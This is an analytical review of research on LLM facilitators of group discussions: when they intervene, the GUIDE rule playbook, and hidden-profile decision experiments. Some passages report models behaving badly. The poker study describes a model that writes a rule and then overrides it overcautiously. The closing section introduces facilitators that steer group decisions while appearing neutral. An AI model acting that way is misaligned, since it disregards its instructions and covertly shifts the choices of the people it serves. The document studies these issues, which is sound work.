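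| Discussions | ModernBERT, intervention | OLMo 2 7B, intervention | ModernBERT, silence | OLMo 2 7B, silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations on regulations | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Wikipedia disputes | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Shared stories | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Formal debates | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Radio and television | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

OLMo had the highest intervention score on four of the five data sets, but it is useless as a facilitator because it almost never correctly predicts when to stay silent. Tsirmpas and colleagues excluded such one-sided results, which left ModernBERT with the best intervention score on every data set. Its main advantage over the LLMs is that it was moderately good at predicting both when to intervene and when to stay silent.

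Some of the larger LLMs intervened too rarely. Outside the Wikipedia disputes, the 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 predicted fewer than one in ten of the real interventions. The same Qwen model had intervened too often in the survey, so whether a model seems to intervene too often or too rarely can depend on how the researchers ask the question.

A classifier has the practical advantage that designers can make it more cautious by requiring a higher probability before it predicts an intervention. Raising that threshold didn't help much in this case, because the classifier found fewer of the real interventions while the share of its predictions that were correct hardly changed.

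### What newer models do

The six LLMs in this study were small or older models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, run in compressed form and without examples in the prompt, so the results do not settle how frontier models behave. The researchers chose open models so that others could repeat the work and personal data would stay on the researchers' own machines.

The 15 newer models that Wang and colleagues tested still tended to speak too soon, but they differed widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best on the turn-by-turn task. It chose a place that some participant considered best 32.8% of the time, which was better than the average for people from outside the conversations. These outsiders were often early too. 39.7% of their placements came before any participant would have accepted the message, a somewhat smaller share than for the models overall.

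The models and the outsiders perform more alike when a placement only has to be acceptable, not ideal. About 51% of the models' placements were acceptable to at least one participant, compared with 54% of the outsiders'. When a message had a place that the whole group could accept, the models found such a place 24% of the time and the outsiders 33%. Choosing a moment that suits everyone is hard for people too. Still, Gemini 3.6 Flash put two-thirds of its messages where no participant would ideally have wanted them.

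## Learning facilitation rules from recorded discussions

If a model tends to speak too soon, its designers can give it rules about when to wait, but writing such rules by hand takes a lot of trial and error, and rules for one kind of discussion may not suit another. GUIDE, the system in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, has an LLM work out the rules from recorded discussions. The facilitator uses the resulting playbook of 53 rules in ordinary English whether a group is debating, negotiating or choosing. The facilitating model is "frozen", meaning its parameters stay the same and only the playbook in its prompt changes.

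### The recordings

The researchers recruited 432 people online, put them in groups of three and had each group hold three short text conversations, which produced 432 recordings. In one conversation, the group discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, without having to agree. In another, it chose a charity to receive $3. In the third, members A, B and C negotiated over real money. A and B could share $9 as a pair, A and C $7, and B and C $5, or all three could share $10. Shares had to be whole dollars. Each member then privately recorded the agreed split, and if the records didn't match, nobody received anything.

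Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM from Google, facilitated every conversation, with a separate prompt for each task. The researchers wrote these prompts by hand and refined them in pilot studies. They call them "expert" prompts, so their finding that GUIDE beat the experts refers to these three prompts, not to human facilitators.

After each conversation, participants rated it and commented on what the facilitator had done well or badly. The researchers used 306 conversations to learn the rules, 39 to check them along the way and 87 for a final test.

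### How the playbook changes

The playbook starts empty and goes through 30 rounds of changes. Each round has six steps.

1. An LLM reads ten recorded conversations along with the participants' ratings and comments. It looks for what led to each complaint or compliment and writes general lessons. It never sees the hand-written prompts.
2. Another LLM, the curator, uses the lessons to add, edit, merge or delete individual rules.
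3. The facilitator model goes through some of the conversations reserved for checking. At selected moments, it decides what it would do under the new playbook and under the previous one, and cites the rules behind each decision.
4. A judge model compares the two decisions without knowing which playbook produced which.
5. An LLM uses the judge's explanation to label each cited rule helpful, harmful or neutral. The program keeps a running count and deletes rules with a bad record, along with any rule that the facilitator hasn't cited for five rounds.
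6. An LLM reviews the judged decisions for problems that came up at least twice. The curator receives these lessons in the next round.

A rule has a bad record if it has at least five helpful and harmful labels combined, more harmful labels than helpful ones, and harmful labels on at least 30% of all its citations. Suppose the facilitator has cited a rule 20 times, and the labels are 4 helpful, 6 harmful and 10 neutral. The program deletes the rule, because 6 out of 20 is 30%. With ten more neutral citations, the harmful share would be 20% and the program would keep it.

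Labeling each rule separately matters because one decision often uses several rules. Blaming every cited rule for a lost comparison would penalize rules that happen to come up in difficult moments. On one set of evidence, that method would assign blame to 27 of 38 citations, compared with only 5 when each rule was labeled separately.

GUIDE adapts ACE, a method that *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced for tasks such as operating software and analyzing financial documents. The paper also shows why the curator edits single rules instead of rewriting the playbook. With an earlier method, an LLM rewrote all its notes at every step. At one point it cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

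GUIDE stores only the lesson from an episode, so an LLM has to decide what the episode had in common with others. A case-based facilitator would store the whole episode and search for a similar one later.

### A judge instead of a right answer

ACE works best when the program gets reliable feedback on whether it succeeded, for instance from running its code. When feedback is unreliable, a playbook can lower the model's score. In Zhang and colleagues' test of labeling financial documents, the model scored 70.7% without a playbook, 76.7% when it could learn from the correct answers as it went along, and 67.3% when it had to learn without them.

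Facilitation has no correct answers to learn from, so GUIDE depends on its judge. To check the judge, the researchers had 20 people compare pairs of possible decisions at 50 moments, with four votes on each. With its first set of instructions, the judge agreed poorly with these people (Cohen's kappa of 0.29, on the same scale as Fleiss's kappa). Learning from that judge also added a bad rule to the playbook that the facilitator must speak after a fixed number of messages, a schedule none of the 20 people had endorsed.

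The researchers then rewrote the instructions so that the judge first classifies the discussion as productive, shallow, confused, stalled, unproductive or settled. If the discussion is productive, the judge counts speaking as a mistake, however long the facilitator has been quiet. It usually counts silence as a mistake when the discussion is shallow, meaning that people have stated preferences without reasons.

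The new judge agreed with the majority on 80% of the moments. The judge can choose either decision or call a tie, so if chance agreement is about one in three, kappa is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.70. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers improved the instructions by studying disagreements and appear to have measured the result on the same 50 moments. People agreed with one another on only 47% of votes, so the judge represents a typical opinion on a question that divides people.

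### What the rules say

Many of the rules are about waiting. When messages arrive less than 20 seconds apart, the facilitator should stay silent, even if a summary is due. When one participant asks another a question, the facilitator should allow at least 30 to 45 seconds for an answer. After a controversial claim, it should wait 60 to 90 seconds. The LLMs that Tsirmpas and colleagues tested tended not to show this restraint.

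Other rules are about what to say:

- Ask one question at a time.
- Invite a silent member to assess the details of a proposal, instead of asking for a general opinion.
- Ask a quiet member to respond to a specific point that someone else has made.
- Step in when one participant claims to give another's consent.
- Don't offer sample numbers, because the group may settle on them.
- Before confirming an agreement, check it against the rules of the task and correct any error immediately.

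Of the 53 rules, 11 keep an instruction from the hand-written prompts nearly intact, and 19 partly match one, often with an added condition. For example, the hand-written prompts warned against disrupting a productive discussion, and the playbook specifies how fast the messages must be coming. The other 23 rules have no counterpart in the hand-written prompts. Some of these deal with people who leave partway through. Under these rules, the facilitator should say who has left, drop any agreement that is no longer possible and tell the others how to finish. The rules on departures won 63 of the 70 comparisons in which the facilitator cited them and the judge had a preference.

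In the Mill Street discussion, the playbook could lead the facilitator either to speak or to stay silent. When B writes "Settled, then," D and E still haven't said anything. One rule is to test an early agreement that lacks reasons, and another is to invite silent members to assess the proposal. A facilitator following these rules might ask D whether closing the street after ten would work for the shops, and D would explain that deliveries come on weekdays. But if the last few messages arrived seconds apart, the rule about rapid exchanges is to stay silent. Another rule is not to question an agreement that is quick, free and enthusiastic. C's "All right, if the shops can manage" is hardly enthusiastic, but a model could overlook that. The researchers found that following the playbook sometimes means accepting a quick agreement that the judge would have questioned.

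Unlike the program by Córdova and colleagues, the playbook has a rule for rudeness. When participants insult or exclude someone, the facilitator should restore respect before returning to the task. The model again has to decide whether B's sarcasm is bad enough to count.

### The test on recorded conversations

The final test used 736 moments from the 87 remaining conversations. The original facilitator had spoken at half of these moments and stayed silent at the rest. For each moment, the judge compared the facilitator's decision with what GUIDE would have done. GUIDE scored 61.4%, with ties counted as half a win, so 50% would mean the two were equally good.

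GUIDE's score of 61.4% includes many ties. It won 274 of the 736 comparisons outright, but its score is equivalent to about 452 wins. The other 178 points must have come from about 356 ties, at half a point each, which leaves about 106 losses. The program automatically recorded a tie whenever both facilitators stayed silent.

GUIDE did better at moments when the original facilitator had spoken (66.9%) than when the facilitator had stayed silent (56.0%). The rules about silence and waiting account for 134 of its 274 wins, mostly at moments when the original facilitator spoke and the judge preferred silence. This breakdown, which comes from the researchers themselves, suggests that GUIDE often wins by keeping quiet, although they attribute its wins to better messages rather than silence.

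The test also favors GUIDE in two ways. First, the judge that scored GUIDE had also shaped its playbook, so the playbook was already fitted to that judge's preferences. Second, the researchers used the 87 test conversations to choose between versions of the learning system. Versions that used other models to write the rules scored 58.5% and 55.8%. The best of several scores is partly due to luck, especially when each version is run only once, so GUIDE would probably score a little lower on new conversations.

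It is also unclear whether learning from real people's reactions made the facilitator better. In the final playbook, 25 rules come only from the recorded conversations and participants' comments, 14 only from the judge's verdicts and 14 from both. But in an earlier comparison, a version that learned from both sources scored 51.6% and one that learned only from the judge scored 51.0%, which is not a significant difference. That comparison used the judge's old instructions, and scoring by the judge favors a system trained only on the judge, so the result does not rule out a benefit.

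### The live test

The researchers then tried the playbook with 462 new participants, who held another 462 conversations in groups of three. The tasks, platform and facilitator model were the same as before. The table compares the two studies. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

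| Measure | Hand-written prompts | Learned playbook | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator messages per conversation | 5.31 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| Facilitator words per conversation | 202.7 | 143.8 | < 0.001 |
| Friction and anger in the group | 1.60 | 1.42 | < 0.001 |
| Comfortable speaking | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
| Psychological safety | 4.62 | 4.67 | 0.057 |
| Felt heard | 4.35 | 4.40 | 0.202 |
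| Unanimous choice of charity | 88.2% | 83.8% | 0.27 |
| Negotiators agreed on who would share the money | 90.3% | 89.6% | 0.85 |
| Agreed shares were valid | 84.6% | 76.8% | 0.11 |

The learned facilitator sent 24.7% fewer messages and used 29.0% fewer words. Participants also reported less friction, although there had been little to begin with. Psychological safety, which the researchers had named as their main measure, improved slightly, but the change just missed statistical significance. The researchers still list higher psychological safety among their findings.

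The drop in friction is the strongest result, but the studies don't show that the rules caused it. The researchers ran one study after the other, with different people, instead of randomly assigning groups to the two facilitators. No group went without a facilitator, and none had a facilitator that used a hand-written prompt with an added instruction to speak less. The groups may have had less friction simply because the facilitator interrupted less. This is plausible because participants in the first study had complained that their facilitator was pushy and failed to "read the room".

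The researchers also report that members of the same group gave more similar ratings of friction, and interpret this as a fairer experience. But the similarity may come from lower average ratings, which have less room to differ near the bottom of the scale. They give the same kind of explanation for the ratings of the facilitator, where disagreement rose as the averages moved away from the top.

Participants rated how much the facilitator had helped the group's productivity lower in the second study (3.66) than in the first (3.96). People in the second study had also begun with lower expectations of an AI facilitator (3.79 against 4.00). The researchers' main comparison subtracts each person's expectation from their later rating, which shrinks the gap between the studies from 0.30 to 0.09 and makes it nonsignificant.

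Subtracting expectations from ratings overcorrects, however, because in these data an extra point of expectation went with only about 0.44 points in the rating, not a full point. When the researchers adjusted at that rate, a significant gap of about 0.21 remained (p = 0.003). Lower expectations did account for most of the drop in satisfaction and comfort with the facilitator.

Some participants seem to have wanted the facilitator to say more. In the second study, people who had welcomed an AI facilitator but ended up dissatisfied had received an average of 3.51 messages per conversation, compared with 4.08 for those who stayed satisfied. The test on recordings could not have revealed this problem because the judge scored each moment separately. Silence could be the better choice at every moment and still leave people feeling that the facilitator had done nothing.

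### Splits that didn't add up

The fall in valid negotiation results with the playbook was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a serious loss. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported counts, runs from a drop of 17 percentage points to a rise of about 2.

The details make it more likely that the effect is real. The share of agreements in which people claimed more than the available money hardly changed (13.1% against 14.5%). Agreements that added up to too little, such as a three-way split of $10 that came to $9, rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138. This increase is significant on its own (p = 0.023), but not after correcting for the number of outcomes the researchers tested.

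A recorded negotiation from the first study shows how a facilitator can prevent such errors. All three members quickly agreed to split $10 equally. The facilitator pointed out that shares had to be whole dollars, so an equal split was impossible. Member A offered to take $2 so that B and C could have $4 each. The facilitator repeated the amounts, confirmed that they added up to $10, and asked B and C whether they agreed.

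The playbook also covers this with a rule about checking an agreement before confirming it. That rule overrides every rule about silence, but the researchers report that the facilitator rarely acted on it. They also found that the learning process had dropped some simple reminders from the hand-written prompts, including the one about whole dollars.

### Explicit rules, read by a model

GUIDE returns to a written list of rules, which LLM facilitators had seemed to make unnecessary. D-Agree's agent had about 200 rules, but they respond to labels such as "idea" or "con", while GUIDE's refer to situations such as shallow agreement or a member doing most of the work. The LLM interprets GUIDE's rules during the discussion, so no classifier needs a category for each situation.

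Staff can read the list of rules before a discussion starts, as they can with fixed templates, although they can't read the messages, which the model has yet to write. They can delete a rule they dislike or put back the reminder about whole dollars without retraining. The facilitator also has to cite its rules for every decision, including decisions to stay silent, so the log contains a stated reason for each one.

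These reasons are harder to check than those of a rule-based program. Anyone can recalculate a z-score, but people may disagree about whether an agreement was enthusiastic. The rules also conflict. After a group agrees, one rule is to close the discussion immediately, while another is to give people time to explain their reasons. The designers of a rule-based program would have to decide which takes priority. In GUIDE, the model often makes that choice each time the conflict comes up.

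Instructions outside the playbook also affect the facilitator, and an audit of only the 53 rules would miss them. The prompt around the playbook, which was the same in both studies, includes standing instructions to speak rarely, to wait for about four or five messages between interventions and to stay silent when unsure.

A model can also state a rule correctly and then decide against it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with simulated poker. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to estimate its chance of winning, restate the betting rule and announce a decision. In one case it estimated 42% when it needed 16.7%. The rule it had just written required a raise if the margin was more than five points, but it only called because it judged its hand marginal.

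Such lapses made up about a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They were much less common with DeepSeek-Reasoner. GUIDE's neglected arithmetic check may be a similar lapse, or the model may not have detected the errors.

Long lists of rules make this harder. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), the share of instructions that models followed fell from about 96% with one instruction to between 20% and 60% with twenty, depending on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules for a short essay, and no model satisfied all the rules when there were 80 or more. Those rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, all applied at once, whereas only some of GUIDE's rules apply at any moment. That should make GUIDE's rules easier to follow,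 but the model first has to work out which ones apply.

Even when a decision is right, the stated reasons may be incomplete. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on applying written rules to cases involving policies, contracts, regulations and basketball trades. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds. In one example, a model rightly rejected a claim but cited a missed deadline that a waiver had excused. The real reason was that the policy didn't cover the claim. The standard was strict, since a valid shortcut could also count as incomplete.

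Automatic checks don't solve this problem yet. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 existing evaluators on pairs of correct answers, one with complete grounds and one without. The best evaluator ranked the complete answer higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model they trained for this task reached 69%.

An organizer who wants to audit a facilitator like GUIDE should therefore compare its rules with what happened in the discussions, as well as read the citations. Counting the splits that didn't add up revealed a problem that an organizer would have missed by reading only the playbook, which has a clear rule about checking agreements.

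## Whether groups share more and decide better

The trials of GUIDE could show how people felt about a discussion, but not much about the quality of the decision, because the choice of which charity to support has no correct answer. A hidden profile task has a best option, which members can find only by pooling what they know. Two research teams have used such tasks in randomized experiments with LLM facilitators. In one experiment, the facilitator got groups to share more facts but not to choose better. In the other, groups with a facilitator chose correctly much more often.

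### Choosing a host city

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups of five, 70 of which also had a human facilitator. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities, Eldoron, Myloria or Cragnio, to host an international sporting event. Participants could look at their own facts throughout but couldn't copy and paste them, so they had to choose which ones to type.

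Ten facts described each city. The researchers counted a favorable fact as 1, an unfavorable one as −1 and a neutral one as 0. Eldoron has seven advantages, such as friendly residents and easy public transportation, and one drawback, its humidity, so its score is 6. Myloria has five advantages and three drawbacks, for a score of 2. Cragnio has four of each and scores 0.

Each participant, identified by a color, saw only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts, and each set made Myloria look best.

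| Facts seen by | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Orange | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Green, Pink and Red (each) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Everyone together | 6 | 2 | 0 |

All five members knew about Eldoron's humidity, but Blue alone knew two of its advantages, Orange alone knew another two, and Red alone knew one more. At least two members knew each of Myloria's advantages, but only Blue knew that visitors find its layout confusing, and only Red knew about the traffic.

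Eldoron therefore still wins if one group member stays silent, but not always if two do. If Orange says nothing, Eldoron loses 2 points and still wins by 4 to 2. If Blue is also silent, the other three can put together only 2 points for Eldoron against 3 for Myloria.

The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions. Seventy groups had no help. Another 71 were told in a single message at the start that people might have different information, and were asked to encourage everyone to share it. Another 70 had a sixth participant as facilitator, and the remaining 70 had GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human facilitators and GPT-4o had the same basic instructions, and neither received any facts about the cities.

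### More facts, but no better choices

| Result | No help | One-time message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional facts mentioned, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose mentioned facts favored Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

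Groups with GPT-4o mentioned the most facts, 2.9 more than groups with no help. That difference is 0.61 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually consider a medium to large effect. The smaller gains from the one-time message and the human facilitators could easily be due to chance. Groups wrote about the same number of messages in all four conditions, so those with GPT-4o mentioned more facts per message.

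The increase seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing. The most active member of each group contributed no more new facts than before, but the least active contributed 0.41 more on average. The share of groups in which everyone added a fact rose from 39% to 61%, which fits this explanation, although the evidence for that rise is weaker (p = 0.044, in a comparison the researchers had not planned).

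In a typical discussion, 68% of GPT-4o's messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. Nearly a quarter of the human facilitators never addressed anyone directly.

None of this led to better decisions. The differences in how often groups chose Eldoron were not significant (p = 0.42), and groups with GPT-4o did slightly worse than groups with no help. A rough 95% confidence interval for that comparison, calculated from the reported percentages, runs from a drop of 23 percentage points to a rise of 6, so this facilitator is unlikely to have a large benefit on this task.

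Alsobay and colleagues added up the scores of the facts each group had mentioned, to see which city those facts favored (third row of the table). With GPT-4o, they favored Eldoron in 63% of groups, but only 23% chose it. Many groups therefore mentioned facts that favored Eldoron overall and still picked another city. The additional facts also did little to change which city was ahead, since the facts favored Eldoron in 60% of groups without any help.

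Groups seem to have given Myloria's facts more weight than Eldoron's. In a statistical model of their choices, one point in Myloria's favor counted as much as almost two in Eldoron's. People may have stuck with the city they liked at first, much as the individuals Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt studied did even when they had every fact. The model describes a pattern across groups but doesn't establish its cause.

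A more charitable interpretation is also possible. Participants did not know the scoring rule, so a group that worried more about traffic than about pleasant breezes had a defensible reason to weigh the facts differently. No group started with all the facts, so it is hard to know how many would have chosen Eldoron under the best conditions.

Participants in all four conditions found the task equally demanding and felt much the same about their groups. On a five-point scale, they rated GPT-4o higher than the human facilitators for drawing out information (by 0.41 points) and summing it up (by 0.59), but they also rated it more distracting (by 0.38). GPT-4o wrote about 550 words in a ten-minute discussion, while a human facilitator wrote about 80. Some people felt rushed. Opinions differed most about GPT-4o calling on people by name. One participant said it "reminded me to start sharing more",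 and another felt "like it singled me out".

Alsobay and colleagues suggest that a facilitator could alternate between collecting facts and evaluating them, or lead the group in ranking the options. Either approach would address the step at which these groups failed, but the researchers have tested neither.

### Choosing a professor

The experiment in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* had 138 groups of three people, with 46 groups in each of three conditions: no facilitator, one LLM facilitator that wrote to the whole group, or a private LLM facilitator for each member. Both kinds of facilitator used GPT-5 to score possible interventions and write the messages.

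The groups had to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and publications. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Everyone saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member privately saw the ratings for two more. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each participant could see.

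| Ratings seen by | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Everyone together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Participant 1 has reason to favor A, the best candidate, from the start, but the others need to learn more. Participant 2 sees three exceptional ratings for B and would have to hear about A's mentorship, teaching and collaborations before rating A above B.

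After at least five minutes of discussion, each member voted separately. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) were correct. With either kind of LLM facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) were correct.

The odds of a correct result were 15 to 31 without a facilitator and 26 to 20 with one, an odds ratio of 2.69 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). The improvement could be anywhere from about 4 to 44 percentage points, so the evidence that a facilitator helps is much firmer than the estimate of how much it helps.

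The researchers excluded 48 of the experiment's original 186 groups, nearly all because someone never cast a final vote. They had set the exclusion rules in advance but don't report how many groups each condition lost. If the facilitators affected who stayed to the end, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable across conditions.

### Better sharing or easier agreement

For each candidate, the members held six ratings privately. For candidate A, groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of these, compared with 1.9 in groups with private facilitators and 2.3 in groups with a shared one. Only groups with a shared facilitator mentioned significantly more than groups without one (p = 0.014 in a one-sided test). Private facilitators may have helped in another way, since their groups repeated public ratings about half as often for a given number of messages and attributes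 discussed.

More sharing explains only a small part of the improvement. Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members of each group could have told that A was best from their own ratings and the chat. All three members could have done so in 15 groups without a facilitator, 12 with private facilitators and 19 with a shared one.

If the facilitated groups had used their knowledge only as well as groups without a facilitator did, about 15 groups with private facilitators and 16 or 17 with a shared one would have chosen correctly. Instead, 26 did in each of these conditions. This calculation relies on small numbers, but it suggests that the facilitators mostly changed how groups used the facts they had.

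Groups in both facilitated conditions wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice of candidate, after adjusting for how much they wrote overall. They also voted unanimously more often. The paper reports odds ratios of 4.11 and 4.75, which correspond to the following numbers of groups.

| Final votes | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for candidate A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
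| All for the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The share of unanimous groups that chose correctly was almost the same in all three conditions (65%, 70% and 68%), but the number of split votes differed greatly.

This could still be a real improvement. The facilitated conditions had 14 or 15 more unanimous groups than the condition without a facilitator, and 11 more correct ones. If facilitators had only pushed divided groups to agree on any candidate, more of the additional unanimous groups should have chosen the wrong one.

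But some of the split groups without a facilitator may already have had two votes for A. Alsobay and colleagues judged a group by its majority's choice, and by that standard those groups would have been correct. A facilitator that won over the third member would have improved the group's score without changing the majority's choice. Counting the individual votes in the split groups would show how often this happened.

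### Writing to the group or to one member

The shared and private facilitators had the same success rate, but with 46 groups each, the data are compatible with a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction.

Córdova and colleagues' data provide little support for their suggestion that private facilitation may be better at helping groups act on limited knowledge. Where at least one member could tell that A was best, 23 of 40 groups with private facilitators chose A, compared with 23 of 41 with a shared one. Groups with private facilitators did better when all three members could tell (10 of 12 chose A, against 13 of 19), but with so few groups, this difference could easily be due to chance.

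Participants showed a clearer preference, rating the shared facilitator higher on all eight survey questions. Seven of the differences were significant. The largest, 0.56 points on a five-point scale, was in whether they felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. Some people with private facilitators disliked not seeing what the others were told. One wished that "the messages were universal info between all participants".

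These ratings seem to conflict with the slogan-writing experiment by Do and colleagues, in which people found private prompts less intrusive than being named by the program in front of everyone. But the two studies tested different mixes of messages: Do and colleagues tested only prompts about participation, while in the hiring experiment far more people with private facilitators received a summary than a nudge. A summary is more useful when the whole group can see and correct it, whereas a nudge concerns one person. A facilitator could therefore post summaries publicly and send nudges privately, though neither experiment tested this combination.

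The shared and private facilitators in the hiring experiment differed in the information they had as well as in their audience. The shared facilitator had a list of which attributes each member knew about, while a private facilitator had such a list only for its own member. This may be one reason groups with a shared facilitator disclosed somewhat more.

### Why the results may differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two experiments. If LLM facilitation had the same true effect on correct decisions in both, a gap this large would appear only about once in a hundred times. But the experiments differed in almost every respect that might matter.

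| | Host city | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Members' own facts | All favor the same wrong option | Each favors a different option, one of them right |
| Rule for the best option | Participants did not know it | Most exceptional ratings |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds and on request | When a scored intervention passed a threshold |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
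| Length of discussion | Exactly 10 minutes | At least 5 minutes |
| Pay | $3.75 | $2.80, plus $1.50 each for a unanimous correct vote |
| Counted as correct | Majority choice | Unanimous vote |

There is strong evidence that starting preferences matter. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. They studied their facts about the candidates, privately named a favorite and handed in their information sheets before the discussion. The researchers then used these preferences to form groups of three, none of which had a facilitator.

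When all three members favored the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups (7%) found the right one. When members disagreed but all favored wrong candidates, 12 of 46 (26%) did. When they disagreed and one of them favored the right candidate, 26 of 42 (62%) did. Every group whose members had all the information from the start chose correctly.

Disagreement helped mainly by making people talk more. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. This led them to say more about the right candidate even when nobody had favored that person at first. The researchers did not assign students to groups entirely at random, because some groups needed a member who already favored the right candidate. Those students might have been better at judging candidates in general.

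The city task resembles the hardest of these situations because everyone's facts favored Myloria, so nobody had an obvious reason to argue against it. More people could also mention Myloria's advantages, so a facilitator that lists pros and cons would record them. In the hiring task, participant 1's facts were a reason to defend A from the beginning, and the other two had reasons to disagree with each other. The right answer was already part of the discussion, and the facilitator only had to help the group settle the argument.

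*The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier experiment with a similar hiring task, in which groups of three also chose among three candidates for a professorship. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that half of the groups whose members each preferred a different candidate chose correctly, compared with 5% of groups with a single dissenter and none of those that agreed at the start.

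Compared with these results, the hiring groups without a facilitator look weak, since only 32.6% succeeded with a similar spread of preferences. With a facilitator, 56.5% succeeded, which is about as well as the diverse groups in the older experiments did without help. The students choosing a pilot sat at a table together and often talked for nearly half an hour, while the hiring groups typically chatted for less than eight minutes. GPT-5 may therefore have helped hurried strangers do what groups with useful disagreements can do by themselves when they take longer. It may not be able to help a group whose members all begin with the same mistake.

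Differences between the facilitators are another possible explanation. GPT-5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, and its program could stay silent when no intervention scored highly enough. It could also challenge the group's favorite, which GPT-4o was not instructed to do. In the city experiment, where groups often had the right facts and still chose Myloria, such a challenge might have helped more than another request for information. GPT-5 also had its list of who knew about which attributes, while GPT-4o had to direct its questions without one.

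A facilitator could help larger groups either more or less than smaller ones. A larger group has more people who might stay silent, so drawing them out could help more. But five people have to fit more facts and opinions into the same chat, and GPT-4o's long messages took up some of the space. In earlier hidden profile studies, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups usually talked longer and spent more of the discussion on facts everyone already knew, but didn't necessarily decide better. The city groups couldn't talk longer because their time was fixed.

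The bonus in the hiring experiment gave people a reason to care about the answer and to agree on it. Groups without a facilitator could earn it too, so the bonus alone cannot explain why facilitated groups did better, but it could have made people pay more attention to what the facilitator wrote. The explicit scoring rule may also have strengthened the facilitator's effect, because a group that knows the rule can read the answer off a summary that lists four exceptional ratings for one candidate and three for another. With a list of pros and cons for Eldoron and Myloria, people still have to decide how much each point matters.

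The two experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference was responsible. A fairer test would run both facilitators on both tasks, with the same pay and the same definition of success. If the GPT-5 program also helped groups choose Eldoron, its design would be the more likely explanation. If neither program did, the starting preferences or the missing scoring rule would become more plausible explanations. Alsobay and colleagues have published their experimental platform and all their transcripts, which should make this test easier to set up.

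Neither experiment compared an LLM with a trained human facilitator. The hiring experiment had no human facilitators. Those in the city experiment were ordinary participants who earned the same $3.75 as everyone else and had only a few lines of instructions. GPT-4o drew more facts out of groups than they did, but they set a much lower standard than trained professionals would.

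## How a facilitator can shift decisions while seeming fair

With a hidden profile task, researchers can check whether a facilitator moved groups toward the right answer, as the one in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* did. Most real decisions have no answer to check against. If a facilitator changes how a council divides its grants, the council may never notice, because it doesn't know what it would have decided without the facilitator. Such a shift is called steering, whether or not it is intended.

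Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, report signs of steering in two experiments in which 879 participants divided real money among charities. Participants preferred having a facilitator, although groups agreed about as much without one. But one charity received a smaller share when a facilitator was present.

### Dividing a donation

The participants worked online in groups of three and had $7,200 to give to nine charities. Each group had three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members first split the money privately, then discussed it by text for five minutes, then split it privately again. The researchers told them that groups with more agreement would have more influence on the final donations.

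The smaller experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short prompt, with instructions to help the group agree on an exact split. Every group had a different model in each round.

The larger experiment, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had one round with a summarizing facilitator, one with a principles-based facilitator and one with no facilitator, in random order. The summarizing facilitator recapped what people had said and pointed out where they agreed or differed. The principles-based facilitator worked from a list of six problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, with a suitable response to each. Both prompts described a "neutral facilitator" and included an instruction not to introduce its own ideas.

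### Why agreement hardly changed

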